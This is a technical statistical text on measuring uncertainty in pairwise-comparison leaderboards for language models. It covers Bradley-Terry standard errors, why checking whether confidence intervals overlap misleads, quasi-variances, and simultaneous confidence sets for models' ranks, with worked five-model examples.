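Some datasets have no finite scores. If F has won all ten of its votes, raising its score always makes the record more probable, so the best score is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten some model in the other. A dataset also fails this condition if a model has lost every vote. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a tie between models in different groups satisfies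 the condition for that split.

When F has won all ten of its votes, its maximum-likelihood score is infinite, but software rarely reports this. The optimiser runs until it meets a stopping rule and returns a large number. Suppose it stops when F is 1,000 points above its opponents. The inverse Hessian then gives a standard error of 980 points, which is large enough to signal a problem. The sandwich and the bootstrap are supposed to be robust, but here they make a meaningless score look precise. The sandwich gives a standard error of 55 points, because the fitted win probability is nearly 1 and every vote is a win, which leaves residuals close to zero. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since every resample of ten wins is ten wins.

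Ten wins out of ten give a lower limit for F's score but no upper limit. A two-sided 95% exact interval puts F's win rate at 69% or more, which means F's score is at least 140 points above its opponents'.

Fang and colleagues note that regularisation, which penalises extreme scores, always produces a finite score. One version adds invented votes. Giving F one extra win and one extra loss puts it 417 points above its opponents, while giving it half a win and half a loss puts it 529 points above. When the number of invented votes changes the score by more than 100 points, the published score mostly reflects the choice of penalty, so waiting for more votes seems better.

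A nearly perfect record also causes problems for the bootstrap. If F has 19 wins and one loss, 36% of resamples will contain no loss, which makes F's score infinite. Dropping those resamples would cut off the upper end of the distribution and make the interval too short.

A disconnected comparison graph causes a different failure. Suppose that A, B and C have met each other, D and E have met each other, and no vote links the two groups. The votes can rank each group internally, but they don't constrain the gap between the groups. H then has two zero eigenvalues instead of one, because each group's scores can shift independently. A proper inversion stops with an error, but with 2,000 votes per connected pair, a general-purpose pseudo-inverse returns a standard error of 5.3 points for the gap between A and D, on which there is no evidence. Counting the zero eigenvalues of H reveals the problem.

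Score gaps are also uncertain when few votes connect two groups of models. If the only votes between the groups were 50 between C and D, every score gap between a model in one group and a model in the other would have a standard error of at least 49 points, however many votes each group collected internally.

Usually, the model being scored is a new one on a well-connected list. If it has m votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its score is about 347/√m points, which is 35 points after 100 votes and 11 after 1,000. For the model with 4,273 votes on Arena's November list, this formula gives a 95% margin of 10.4 points, and Arena reported 10. The formula assumes that the model's score is roughly normal, which is reasonable once it has a few dozen wins and a few dozen losses. Before that, the margin can be very lopsided, as it was for F.

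### Many models and few comparisons each

Textbook guarantees for these formulas assume that the number of models stays fixed as the number of votes grows. But leaderboards add models as they collect votes, so the number of scores to estimate also grows. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, analyzed the case where both numbers grow and most pairs of models are never compared.

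In their setting, chance decides which pairs meet, with the same probability for every pair, and each pair that meets gets the same number of votes. They prove that each score's error is approximately normal with standard error

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes),

which is one over the square root of the model's diagonal cell in H. No matrix inversion is needed. For any fixed handful of models, the errors are also approximately independent. (The interval printed in the paper multiplies by the square root where it should divide, a slip that its own theorem makes easy to spot.)

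This shortcut works well for long lists of models. For five models it gives 3.9 points instead of the correct 3.1, because it ignores that each model is part of the average on which the scores are centred. In a balanced design its result is too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), so the excess is 25% with five models, 2% with 50 and almost nothing with 427.

The theorem requires the range of true scores to stay bounded as the number of models, K, grows. It also requires the average number of opponents per model to grow faster than (ln K)^1.5, though each pair that meets needs only one vote. For 427 models, (ln K)^1.5 is about 15, while keeping the graph connected takes about ln K, or 6, opponents per model. Because the condition only describes a growth rate, we can't use it to tell whether 20 opponents are enough or 200 are needed.

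Gao and colleagues also ran simulations with one vote per meeting and true scores spread over about 350 rating points. With 500 or more models, the errors closely followed the normal curve. But the simulations had many more meetings per model than the theorem requires. With 500 models, each met about 240 others, nearly half the field. The results support the normal approximation for a leaderboard with hundreds of votes per model, but don't show whether it holds for one with 20.

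The assumption that pairs meet at random is harder to satisfy. Gao and colleagues allow the probabilities to differ between pairs, but only by a bounded factor, which excludes pairs that can never meet. Fang and colleagues describe later proofs that cover fixed and less even comparison graphs, provided the model with the most comparisons doesn't have too many more than the model with the fewest. Without such a limit, the slow convergence of scores for models with few comparisons can slow the convergence of the other scores. For a long-running leaderboard with a few barely tested models, the other models' standard errors are therefore more trustworthy if they hardly change when the scores are fitted without those few.

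## Testing the gap between two models instead of looking for overlap

The votes are enough to distinguish A from C, even though their score intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 1506 to 1518 and C's from 1495 to 1507, an overlap of about a point. But A leads C by 11 points and the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 20.6 points and excludes zero. A reader who wants to know whether A is better than C will probably compare only the score intervals and wrongly conclude that the votes can't settle it.

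Judging a difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap is an old and common mistake. In *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong and Poirier (2025) trace attempts to deal with it back to 1936. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared the overlap rule with the standard test because data analysts often relied on overlap.

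### Two different thresholds

Write s₁ and s₂ for the standard errors of two scores. Each 95% score interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its score, so the two intervals separate when

gap > 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂).

In other words, the gap must exceed the sum of the half-widths. A test of whether the two true scores are equal uses the standard error of the difference instead. At the 5% level it finds a difference when

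gap > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × covariance).

The covariance measures how much the errors in the two scores move together, and it is zero if they are independent. In that case, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is always less than the sum of the standard errors themselves. The overlap rule instead adds the two margins of error, as if every sample made one score too high and the other too low by their full margins.

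For two independent, equally precise scores, the overlap rule requires a gap of 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors of a score. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a score, so this gap equals 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while a test of the difference requires only 1.96. If the models were equally good, their intervals would separate in only 0.6% of samples, although most readers assume the figure is 5%. In a simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for samples from populations with the same mean overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 runs, close to the 99.4% the formula gives.

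Separated intervals are still good evidence of a difference. The standard error of a difference can't exceed s₁ + s₂, whatever the covariance, so a gap large enough to separate the intervals is also large enough to pass the test. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) prove this in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* and use US commuting times to show that the converse is false. The average trip to work took 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals overlap, since Colorado's starts at 24.20 and Michigan's ends at 24.27, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes.

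If two scores have equal margins of error and their errors are independent, checking for overlap is misleading only when the gap between the scores is between 1.4 and 2 margins. In that range, the intervals overlap even though the test detects a difference. The test doesn't detect smaller gaps, and the intervals don't overlap when the gap is larger.

The range of gaps where the test finds a difference but the intervals still overlap is smaller, relative to the margins, when the margins are unequal. If the errors are close to independent, the test separates two models with 3-point margins once they are 4.2 points apart, but their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 6 points. For margins of 3 and 10 points, the smallest and largest in Arena's November top ten, the test finds a difference at 10.4 points and the intervals stop overlapping at 13.

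In the five-model leaderboard, a test of a single pair finds a difference when the gap between the two scores exceeds 9.6 points, but their intervals don't separate until it exceeds 12.2. Only A and C have a gap between these thresholds. If their true gap were 11 points, the test would detect a difference in 61% of samples and the overlap rule in 40%. With 1.6 times as many votes, the intervals would separate at 9.6 points.

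### Covariance and the choice of zero point

The five-model threshold of 12.2 points is 2.48 standard errors of the difference, lower than the 2.77 for independent scores. The five scores have to average 1500, so an error that raises A's score must lower the others. This gives any two of them a correlation of −0.25. The variance of their difference is therefore larger than the sum of their variances:

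3.11² + 3.11² + 2 × 0.25 × 3.11² = 24.1, whose square root is 4.9.

With K models and equal votes for every pair, the correlation between two models' estimated scores is −1/(K − 1). For two models it is −1, because one score is the negative of the other, and the overlap rule then gives the same answer as the test. For 427 models it is almost zero. So on a long, centred and fairly balanced leaderboard, a reader who has only the printed margins can approximate the margin of the gap by squaring the two models' margins, adding them and taking the square root.

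This shortcut fails if the leaderboard sets its zero point differently. Suppose the publisher fixes E at 1481 and measures the other models from there. E's interval vanishes, and the other models' margins grow from 6.1 to 9.6 points because each score now contains the error of a full comparison with E. An error in estimating E's strength shifts A, B, C and D by the same amount, so any two of their scores have a correlation of +0.5. The standard error of every difference is still 4.9 points.

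Which intervals overlap does depend on which model is fixed. With E fixed, E's interval separates from another model's when their scores are 9.6 points apart, the same gap the test requires, but the intervals of any other two models separate only at 19.3 points. If A is fixed instead, the 19.3-point threshold applies to the pairs without A.

| Pair | Difference interval | Score intervals if scores average 1500 | Score intervals if E is fixed | Score intervals if A is fixed |
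|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 1.4 to 20.6 | overlap | overlap | separate |
| A–D | 3.4 to 22.6 | separate | overlap | separate |
| D–E | 8.4 to 27.6 | separate | separate | overlap |

All three pairs pass the single-pair test. Whether a reader could tell this by looking for overlap depends on a convention unrelated to the models.

Social scientists call this the "reference category problem", which Gayle and Lambert (2006) describe for regression models. A table might give the effect of each occupation relative to one baseline occupation. Its standard errors then cover comparisons with the baseline but not comparisons between two other occupations. Likewise, if a leaderboard has a fixed reference model, its margins don't cover comparisons between two other models. This is easy to miss because the table prints a margin beside every model except the reference.

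### Publishing the differences

The most direct remedy is to publish the difference intervals. For five models they fit in a small triangular table, a layout that *When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* also recommends:

| | Lead over B | Lead over C | Lead over D | Lead over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (−4.6 to 14.6) | 11 (1.4 to 20.6) | 13 (3.4 to 22.6) | 31 (21.4 to 40.6) |
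| B | | 6 (−3.6 to 15.6) | 8 (−1.6 to 17.6) | 26 (16.4 to 35.6) |
| C | | | 2 (−7.6 to 11.6) | 20 (10.4 to 29.6) |
| D | | | | 18 (8.4 to 27.6) |

Six of the ten intervals exclude zero. The table also shows how large each lead could be, which a label of "different" or "not different" would leave out. B's lead over D could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 18 points, so it would be wrong to report the two models as equal.

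A leaderboard of 427 models has too many pairwise differences to print. The operator can instead let readers pick a model and see the intervals for its gaps to all the others, which suits a developer who cares about one model. The operator can also publish the full covariance matrix in a file, so that anyone can compute the interval for any difference.

### Quasi-variances

Quasi-variances compress that matrix into one number per model. The idea is to find numbers q₁, q₂ and so on, such that for every pair of models

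variance of the difference ≈ q₁ + q₂.

A reader can then treat the scores as if they were independent. *QV Calculator* (Firth, 2000) chooses the numbers that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between log(q₁ + q₂) and the logarithm of the pair's true variance. Using logarithms controls the relative error. An earlier method controlled the absolute error, which can approximate small variances badly in order to fit large ones. On a leaderboard, the small variances belong to the models with the most votes, which are often the ones readers most want to compare.

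The calculation uses only the variances of differences, so the choice of reference model doesn't affect the result. In the five-model example, each quasi-variance is half of 24.1, or 12.05, and its square root is a "quasi standard error" of 3.47 points. Combining two of these again gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the difference, whether the scores are set to average 1500 or E's score is fixed.

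Firth's example concerns damage to five types of cargo ship, with type 1 as the reference. The conventional standard errors of types 2 and 3 are 0.231 and 0.427. Treating them as independent gives the difference between the two types a standard error of 0.486, which is 25% larger than the correct value of 0.387. The quasi standard errors are 0.113 and 0.374, which combine to 0.391. The approximation is within 1% for all ten pairs of ship types. For a second variable, the period in which the ship was built, the largest error for any pair is 6.5%.

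*Quasi-variances* (Firth and de Menezes, 2004) gives bounds on the approximation error and reports high accuracy in a variety of settings. With three models the approximation is exact, because three quasi-variances are enough to reproduce the variances of the three pairwise differences. It is also exact for the five-model leaderboard if all the differences have the same variance.

Quasi-variances work less well when a leaderboard has poorly connected groups. In the earlier example, only 50 votes link A, B and C to D and E. Gaps within a group have standard errors of 6 to 8 points, while gaps between the groups have standard errors of about 50. No set of quasi-variances can fit both. The sum (q of A + q of D) + (q of B + q of E) contains the same four numbers as (q of A + q of B) + (q of D + q of E), so the variances between groups can't be large while those within groups are small. Firth's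 program reports the largest error in its approximation, and a leaderboard that publishes quasi-variances should do the same. If that error is large, readers need the covariance matrix.

### Intervals made for comparison

Some readers will look for overlap regardless of the caption. In *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, Goldstein and Healy (1995) therefore adjusted the intervals so that readers can compare estimates this way. For two independent, equally precise estimates, they replace the multiplier 1.96 with 1.96/√2, or about 1.39. The resulting intervals have a confidence level of about 83% and separate exactly when the difference is significant at the 5% level.

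With more than two estimates of unequal precision, a single multiplier can't give every pair the target error rate, so Goldstein and Healy choose one that meets the target on average across pairs. In an example from Wright and colleagues with three states and a 10% target, this method gives 79% intervals, and the actual error rates for the three pairs are 8.0%, 10.7% and 11.9%. That seems tolerable for a chart, though a pair near the threshold could come out as either significant or not.

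The popular advice to "use 84% intervals" is risky on a leaderboard because it assumes independent scores. If the publisher fixes E's score and draws 83% intervals with the usual standard errors, every other model gets a margin of 6.8 points and E gets none. A model as good as E would appear to differ from it 17% of the time. *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends the adjustment to correlated estimates.

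A simpler method for a leaderboard is to compute the quasi standard errors and then multiply them by 1.39. In the five-model example, this gives every model a margin of 4.8 points. A's interval runs from 1507.2 to 1516.8 and C's from 1496.2 to 1505.8, so these two don't overlap, but A's and B's do. For all ten pairs, checking for overlap gives the same result as the single-pair test.

Armstrong and Poirier run every pairwise test first, then search for the confidence level at which interval overlap agrees with as many of the tests as possible. They flag any pairs that still disagree. In data from an experiment on political partisanship, the overlap of 95% intervals disagreed with the tests for 7 of 30 pairs, while any level from about 82% to 86% matched all 30. On the five-model leaderboard, any level between about 80% and 92% works if the scores average 1500, but the range is 58% to 74%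 if E's score is fixed instead. No single level works in every case, but the method can be used with any test, including one that corrects for many pairs.

Adjusted intervals make each score look more precise than it is. Wright and colleagues suggest drawing both intervals on the same bar, with cross-marks for the adjusted interval inside the full-length ordinary one. The chart then needs a caption explaining that the cross-marks are for comparing scores.

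### One pair or the whole ranking

These remedies make it easier to declare a difference, but leaderboard readers seem more likely to believe in too many differences than too few. Although the overlap rule is too strict for one pair chosen in advance, a ranking involves comparing many pairs at once.

Suppose all five models were equally good. A test of A against C, chosen before the votes were seen, would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Someone who waited for the results and then tested the first-place model against the last-place one would wrongly find a difference 29% of the time. This is also the chance that at least one of the ten pairs would show a difference when tested on its own. Under the overlap rule, at least one pair of intervals would fail to overlap 9.5% of the time. So even the overlap rule is too lenient for the whole table if the publisher wants at most a 5% chance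 of any false claim.

False positives increase quickly as the list gets longer. Among 427 equally good models with evenly spread votes, about 4,500 pairs would pass the single-pair test, and about 500 pairs would have score intervals that don't overlap. The overlap rule offers some protection because its threshold happens to be high, but that threshold depends on the margins and the zero point, not on the number of pairs. Anyone who wants a stricter standard should choose it deliberately and apply it to the score differences.

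In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) call the order of two models "statistically resolved" only if the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. That interval must come from a set that covers all the relevant gaps at once with the stated probability. A developer who planned before the votes came in to compare A with C can report that A is better. A publisher who prints the order A, B, C, D, E is making claims about ten pairs and needs wider intervals, and the lower end of the interval for A's lead over C is only 1.4 points above zero.

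## Building confidence sets for ranks

A publisher can show how certain the order A, B, C, D, E is by giving each model a range of positions that its true rank could plausibly take. The standard way to build these ranges comes from *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020). The paper ranks American neighbourhoods and national school systems, but its method works for anything with estimated scores, provided one can compute valid intervals for the differences between those scores.

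For one model among K, the steps are:

1. Compute an interval for the gap between this model and each of the others, wide enough that all K − 1 intervals contain the true gaps at once with 95% probability.
2. Count the models proved better, whose intervals lie entirely on the side where they beat this model, and the models proved worse, whose intervals lie entirely on the other side.
3. Let the rank set run from 1 + (number proved better) to K − (number proved worse).

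The separate 95% intervals from the previous section don't jointly have 95% coverage, but they can illustrate the counting. C trails A by 11 points and leads E by 20, and both intervals exclude zero, so A counts as better than C and E counts as worse. The intervals for C's gaps to B and D include zero, so neither model counts as better or worse than C. With one of the five models better and one worse, C's set runs from rank 2 to rank 4. The same counting gives 1–2 for A, 1–4 for B, 2–4 for D and 5 for E.

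These sets are too narrow to publish together. If five models are equally good, there is a 29% chance of at least one false difference, and therefore a 29% chance that some model's set leaves out its true rank of 1.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five American commuting zones, ranked by how well children from poorer families do there. Albany ranks last, with an estimate of 0.331 and the smallest standard error by far, 0.002. Its rank set is still 4–5, because Jordan, the zone above it, has an estimate of 0.413 with a standard error of 0.050, so Jordan's true value could be below Albany's. Similarly, a model's rank can be uncertain because another model has too few votes. When a leaderboard adds a new model that can't yet be distinguished from any other, every existing rank set extends one place lower.

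### Why the sets cover the true ranks

The proof is short. Suppose that all the intervals for A's gaps contain the true gaps.

- Every model proved better than A really is better, so A's true rank is at least 1 + (number proved better).
- Every model proved worse really is worse. That leaves at most K − 1 − (number proved worse) models that could be better, so A's true rank is at most K − (number proved worse).

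A's true rank is therefore in the set whenever all the intervals contain their true values. This happens with at least 95% probability, so the set contains A's true rank with at least 95% probability.

Coverage is at least 95%, and usually higher, because an interval can miss the true gap without making the rank set wrong. If A's true lead over E were 50 points and the interval stopped at 45, the interval would exclude the true lead but still correctly place A ahead. The true rank can fall outside the set only if an interval places the wrong model ahead.

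The proof takes the difference intervals as given and doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model or the normal distribution. Any fault in the intervals carries over to the rank sets. If the standard errors don't account for a few people having cast a quarter of the votes, both the intervals and the rank sets will be too narrow.

### One model or the whole table

A marginal rank set, which suits a developer asking about its own model, needs joint intervals for that model's K − 1 gaps only. In the example this means four gaps. Simultaneous rank sets, which suit the publisher of a whole table, need joint intervals for all ten pairs. (A buyer who asks only which models could be the best needs a different kind of set again.)

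The four marginal intervals for A extend 2.44 standard errors (12.0 points) on either side of the estimated gap. A's leads of 13 points over D and 31 over E exceed that, but its lead of 11 over C doesn't, so A's marginal set is 1–3. The simultaneous intervals extend 13.4 points, which is more than A's lead over D, so A's set grows to 1–4.

A marginal set's guarantee holds only if the reader chooses the model before seeing the votes. If the five models were equally good and a journalist looked up the marginal set of whichever came last, that set would exclude the true rank in about 10% of samples instead of the guaranteed 5% or less. Simultaneous sets avoid this problem because they cover the true ranks of all the models together, so a reader can choose any model after seeing the votes.

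Avelar Menendez and colleagues apply both kinds of set to Bradley-Terry scores that change with the prompt. Each model's score is a constant plus a term that depends on features of the prompt, such as its length, so the estimated gap between two models and its standard error vary with length. They fitted these scores to about 55,000 Arena votes and looked at five older models, including a version of GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-7b. The rank sets were narrow for short prompts and wide for long ones. They define the sets for one prompt length fixed in advance, so a reader who searches all lengths for the one where a favourite model does best is making many more comparisons than the intervals allow for.

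### Finding the critical value

Joint intervals, like separate ones, are the estimated gap plus or minus a critical value times the gap's standard error. For joint intervals, the critical value has to be larger than 1.96, and there are several ways to find it.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of intervals. With ten pairs, each interval is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, which gives a critical value of 2.81, so two models must be 13.8 points apart before the intervals separate them. The correction is valid however the estimates depend on one another. The critical value also grows slowly with the number of intervals, reaching only 5.0 for all the pairs on a list of 427 models.

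Tukey's method bounds the largest difference between any two errors, so all the other differences fall within the same bound. For K independent errors with the same normal distribution, this largest difference is the range, meaning the largest error minus the smallest. With five errors, the range stays below 3.86 standard deviations 95% of the time. Dividing by √2 converts this to 2.73 standard errors of a difference, or 13.4 points. The five centred scores aren't independent, but the bound still applies because centring subtracts the same amount from every error, so the range doesn't change.

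Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet used Tukey's method for rank sets in 2022. Chetverikov and colleagues point out that the software for it assumes independent, normally distributed scores and produces only simultaneous sets. Assuming independence can lead to serious errors on a leaderboard. Given the five models' ordinary standard errors of 3.1 points, the program would calculate the standard error of a difference as 4.4 points instead of 4.9. Its threshold would then be 12.0 points, and it would wrongly report A as proved better than D. Quasi standard errors, which are designed to be combined this way, would give the right threshold.

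When models have very different numbers of votes, Tukey's equal variances no longer hold and simulation is the better choice. Chetverikov and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Start from the estimated covariance matrix of the scores.
2. Draw a random error for every model at once from a normal distribution with mean zero and that covariance matrix.
3. For every pair, take the difference between the two errors, ignore its sign and divide it by the standard error of that pair's gap.
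4. Keep the largest of these numbers. For a marginal set, look only at pairs that include the chosen model.
5. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of the saved maxima as the critical value.

In the balanced example, this gives Tukey's 2.73 again, apart from simulation error. With 1,000 repetitions, the 13.4-point threshold typically moves by about a quarter of a point from run to run. In roughly one run in twenty, it would fall below 13 and we would conclude that A is better than D. With 100,000 repetitions, the threshold moves by less than 0.03 points, and the computation is still fast because it doesn't require refitting the scores.

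### The chi-square region

The 2024 Chatbot Arena paper by Chiang and colleagues started from a single region for the whole list of scores. The region contains every list of true scores θ for which

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ c²,

where θ̂ holds the estimated scores, Σ is their covariance matrix and c² is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution. (One model's score is left out as the reference, so that Σ has an inverse.) With five models there are four free scores, c² is 9.49 and c is 3.08. Geometrically, the region is an ellipsoid around the estimates.

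Within this ellipsoid, the gap between two models can differ from its estimate by at most 3.08 standard errors, or 15.1 points. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses an ellipsoid in the same way to compare win rates. For each pair of models, it checks whether the ellipsoid reaches the plane on which their win rates are equal. If the ellipsoid doesn't reach that plane, the order of the pair is settled. The paper counts a tie as a win for neither side, so the win rates don't add up to a fixed total and it uses as many degrees of freedom as there are models. For five models, that would raise the 15.1-point limit to 16.3 points.

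Chiang and colleagues instead reduced the ellipsoid to one interval per model and checked whether the intervals overlapped. In the example, each interval would extend 3.08 × 3.1 = 9.6 points either way, so two models would have to be 19.1 points apart for their intervals not to overlap. The method therefore combines the width of the ellipsoid with the weakness of the overlap rule. D's 18-point lead over E is enough to rank D higher under every other joint method here, but not under this one.

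In 2020, Klein, Wright and Wieczorek proposed a milder version of the overlap approach. They use score intervals that hold jointly and count how many lie entirely above or entirely below a given model's interval. With Bonferroni intervals for the five scores, the threshold is 16.0 points.

| Method | Threshold in standard errors of a difference | Threshold in points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
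| Separate tests, no correction | 1.96 | 9.6 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Marginal sets | 2.44 | 12.0 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Tukey or simulated maximum | 2.73 | 13.4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 2.81 | 13.8 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Chi-square region, differences | 3.08 | 15.1 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Overlap of Bonferroni score intervals | 3.26 | 16.0 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 5 |
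| Overlap of chi-square score intervals | 3.90 | 19.1 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 4–5 |

The choice between the joint methods on differences hardly matters for five models, but it matters a great deal for long lists. The chi-square ellipsoid protects every weighted comparison that anyone could form from the scores, such as the average of A and B against the average of C and D. Ranking doesn't require this protection, which widens the margins quickly as the number of models grows. With 427 models, the chi-square critical value is 21.8, against 5.0 for Bonferroni. Suppose two of these models have ordinary 95% margins of 5 points each and nearly independent errors. Bonferroni would separate them at a gap of 18 points, the ellipsoid at 79 and the overlap of chi-square intervals at 111. By comparison, the first ten models on Arena's November list span 26 points.

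I expect most publishers will do best using the simulated maximum and checking their code against Bonferroni, which should always give a slightly larger value.

### Dropping the pairs already settled

Once the order of some pairs is settled, a stepwise method removes those pairs and recomputes the critical value for the rest, which lowers their threshold. In the example, the first pass of Tukey's method settles the four pairs that include E. The six remaining pairs are all among A to D, and Tukey's threshold for four models is 12.6 points. A's 13-point lead over D now exceeds the threshold, which narrows A's set to ranks 1–3 and D's to ranks 2–4.

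Chetverikov and colleagues, however, require a stepwise procedure to control the chance of any mistake, including putting two unequal models in the wrong order. One cautious way is to treat each direction as a separate hypothesis, so that ten pairs give 20 hypotheses. Rejecting "A is no better than E" then leaves the reverse hypothesis, "E is no better than A", on the list. As a result, the threshold falls only to about 13.05 points, just above A's lead of 13. Whether A can be fourth therefore depends on a detail of the procedure that readers of the leaderboard would not see. A publisher who uses a stepwise method should choose the version before the votes come in.

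According to Chandra and Xie's *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets for a Broad Class* (2025), Holm's *Confidence intervals for ranks* applies the stepwise idea to one model at a time. The method first divides the permitted error among the model's K − 1 comparisons. For A, a two-sided version would start from a threshold of 12.3 points, close to the 12.0 of the simulated marginal set.

Two rank sets can also overlap when the data establish which competitor is better. If A's set is 1–3 and D's is 2–4, a reader could think that D might be second and A third, even though the method got those sets by concluding that A is better than D. Publishing the list of resolved pairs next to the rank sets helps avoid this misreading.

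### When two models are exactly equal

If A and B tie for first place, one can call both of them first, call both second, or give each the average of 1.5. Chetverikov and colleagues cover all these conventions with one formula:

rank = ω × (number of models at least as good, counting itself) + (1 − ω) × (1 + number strictly better).

A tied model gets the best position in the tie when ω is 0, the worst when ω is 1 and the average when ω is ½. The definition used for the five models, one plus the number of models with a higher true score, corresponds to ω = 0.

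The general construction works in all of these cases. If A and B are equal, the true gap is zero, and a correct interval for it contains zero. B then counts as neither better nor worse than A, so A's set allows for B being ranked above or below A. When all the intervals are correct, the set contains every position in the tie. Chatzi and colleagues define a model's true position as a range and require the estimated set to contain all of it.

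Two different language models are unlikely to be exactly equal, though a leaderboard could list the same model under two names. Near ties are much more common and cause nearly the same difficulty, because no realistic number of votes will separate models that are a tenth of a point apart.

### Are the sets too wide?

After 20,000 votes, the simultaneous sets show only that E is last. The other four could be in any order. Ranks on larger leaderboards can be even less certain. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics list in October 2026, the top model's range ran from 1 to 29, and the ranges for the first five models contained 27 positions on average.

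The critics have a point about coverage. If the true scores equaled the estimates, the Tukey sets would contain all five true ranks in about 99.9% of samples, far above the nominal 95%. The uncorrected sets would already do so in about 99%, so the correction would widen three of the five sets to gain only about one percentage point of coverage.

But the answer changes if the leading models are closer in strength than their scores suggest. If A, B, C and D were equally good and E far behind, the uncorrected sets would exclude at least one true rank in 20% of samples, and the Tukey sets in about 3%. We can't tell from the votes which of these situations holds. Close scores at the top are normal on these leaderboards, so the Tukey correction seems worthwhile for anyone who publishes the full table.

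Mogstad and colleagues found that the same method can give narrow or wide sets depending on the data. Their sets for the 50 most populous American commuting zones were narrow, and only a few countries could plausibly belong among the top three or bottom three in international school tests. When they ranked all commuting zones, or smaller areas such as counties, the sets became much less informative. They also examined a housing experiment around Seattle that helped poor families move to "high-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as those with estimates in the top third. Some neighbourhoods might have been in the top third only because of sampling error, so families might have moved there without gaining higher mobility.

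Some methods give needlessly wide sets. Mogstad and colleagues compared their joint intervals for score differences with Klein, Wright and Wieczorek's joint intervals for the scores themselves. They proved that score intervals never give smaller rank sets when there are only two populations, or when all populations have equal variances and sample sizes. In their simulations, score intervals generally gave much larger sets for every population. However, readers can work out rank sets from a printed table of score intervals by counting, as long as the publisher has made the intervals joint.

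Chandra and Xie say that Tukey's method can be conservative when the true scores are close together, which in a balanced design is true of the sets' width but not their coverage. The sets must be wide if the models are nearly equal, but they cover the true ranks exactly 95% of the time when all the models are equal.

### Guarantees without large samples

The methods above assume that estimated gaps are roughly normal. Joint intervals depend more on this assumption than separate ones do, because their critical values are larger. A normal draw falls beyond a critical value of 5.0 about once in 3.6 million tries on each side. For a model with a few dozen votes, the normal approximation can be poor at much smaller values.

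Polls allow an exact solution when each respondent sees all five models' answers and picks one favourite. Among the respondents who picked either A or B, the number who picked A follows a binomial distribution, with a probability of one half if the two models are equally popular. Chetverikov and colleagues describe a method that tests each pair this way and combines the tests stepwise, with a guarantee that holds for any sample size. If A got 40 choices and B got 25, the one-sided probability of a split at least this lopsided under equal popularity would be about 4%. With 20 directional hypotheses, the first step requires a probability of at most 0.25%, which would take a split of at least 45 to 20 among the same 65 respondents.

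Chandra and Xie's own method covers a wider range of data. It treats the observed data as generated from the true scores and random noise with a known distribution. Knowing the actual noise value would reveal the true ranking. Because that value is unknown, the method considers every noise value in a region that has 95% probability, finds the ranks compatible with each, and collects them into a confidence set. With normally distributed estimates, this is close to using joint difference intervals. The method improves on those intervals when samples are small or the noise isn't normal.

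A second step removes orders that disagree too much with the observed ranking. The method generates artificial noise, subtracts its effect from the data and ranks the results. It keeps only the orders that reverse fewer pairs of the observed ranking than a chosen limit.

Chandra and Xie tested the method in three simulations with 1,000 repetitions each:

| Simulated data | Coverage of 95% marginal sets |
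|---|---|
| 16 populations with skewed data, ranked by their upper quartiles | 97.8% to 98.9% |
| 14 football teams with heavy-tailed noise | 95.0% to 97.3% |
| 20 hospitals with unequal variances | 94.4% to 98.6% |

Coverage is at or above the target almost everywhere, and the few lower values are within simulation error. In the first simulation, the sets for all 16 populations simultaneously contained the true ranks 97.6% of the time. But the sets averaged 9.4 places out of 16, and more than 11 in the middle of the list. A rough calculation suggests that, with the 100 observations each population had, joint difference intervals would have narrowed most sets to three or four places, unless the populations' centres were bunched together.

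The comparison on real data is more favourable to Chandra and Xie's sets. They compared them with simultaneous sets built from bootstrapped differences, using data in which each person chose a favourite from each of the 120 possible groups of three among ten jokes. With ten people, Chandra and Xie's sets contained 5.6 positions on average, against 7.0 for the bootstrap. With 80 people, the averages were 1.8 and 3.0. The jokes' true ranks are unknown, so the comparison can't show whether either kind of set contains them. Treating each person's choices as independent probably makes both kinds too narrow.

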